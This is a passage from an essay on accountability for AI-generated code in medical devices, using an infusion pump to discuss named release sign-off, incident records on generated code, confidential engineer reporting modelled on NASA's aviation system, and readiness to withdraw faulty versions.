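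Each release also needs a named person with the power to refuse it. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener asks whether people can take responsibility for harm done by AI simply by declaring that they do. A declaration may well create a duty to explain, but it can't give anyone control they didn't have. Signing the pump's release should therefore count as taking responsibility only if the signatory had time to examine the code, understood the hazard and could have refused. Requiring a manager who overrules a refusal to sign in the engineer's place would help keep the engineer from being blamed for a decision they didn't control.

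Incident reports should include a question about whether generated code was involved, and the manufacturer should have to answer it from its records. Finding no injuries linked to generated code is stronger evidence of safety when a larger share of such injuries can be traced. If better records raised that share from one in a thousand to one in ten, finding none would support an upper limit on the number of injuries a hundred times lower. Reports of near misses would be even more useful, because near misses are more common than injuries.

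People report less when reporting gets them punished. American aviation addresses this with a confidential reporting system run by NASA rather than by the regulator, the FAA. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid an FAA penalty. A similar system for software would let engineers admit approving a change without reading it, which would help future patients more than dismissing the engineer would. It shouldn't protect deliberate concealment of the kind the Horizon inquiry found.

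Finally, a company needs a way to withdraw code. For the pump, this means knowing which version runs in which hospital, keeping an earlier version ready to reinstall, and deciding in advance who can order the change. The earlier version must predate the bug. Microsoft's gateway bug had been in service for months before it caused an outage, so engineers had to build a new update while customers waited. A ward can't wait like that, and switching off every pump could kill patients who depend on them. To be able to withdraw one kind of pump, a hospital therefore needs a second kind, preferably with critical code that doesn't come from the same AI model.
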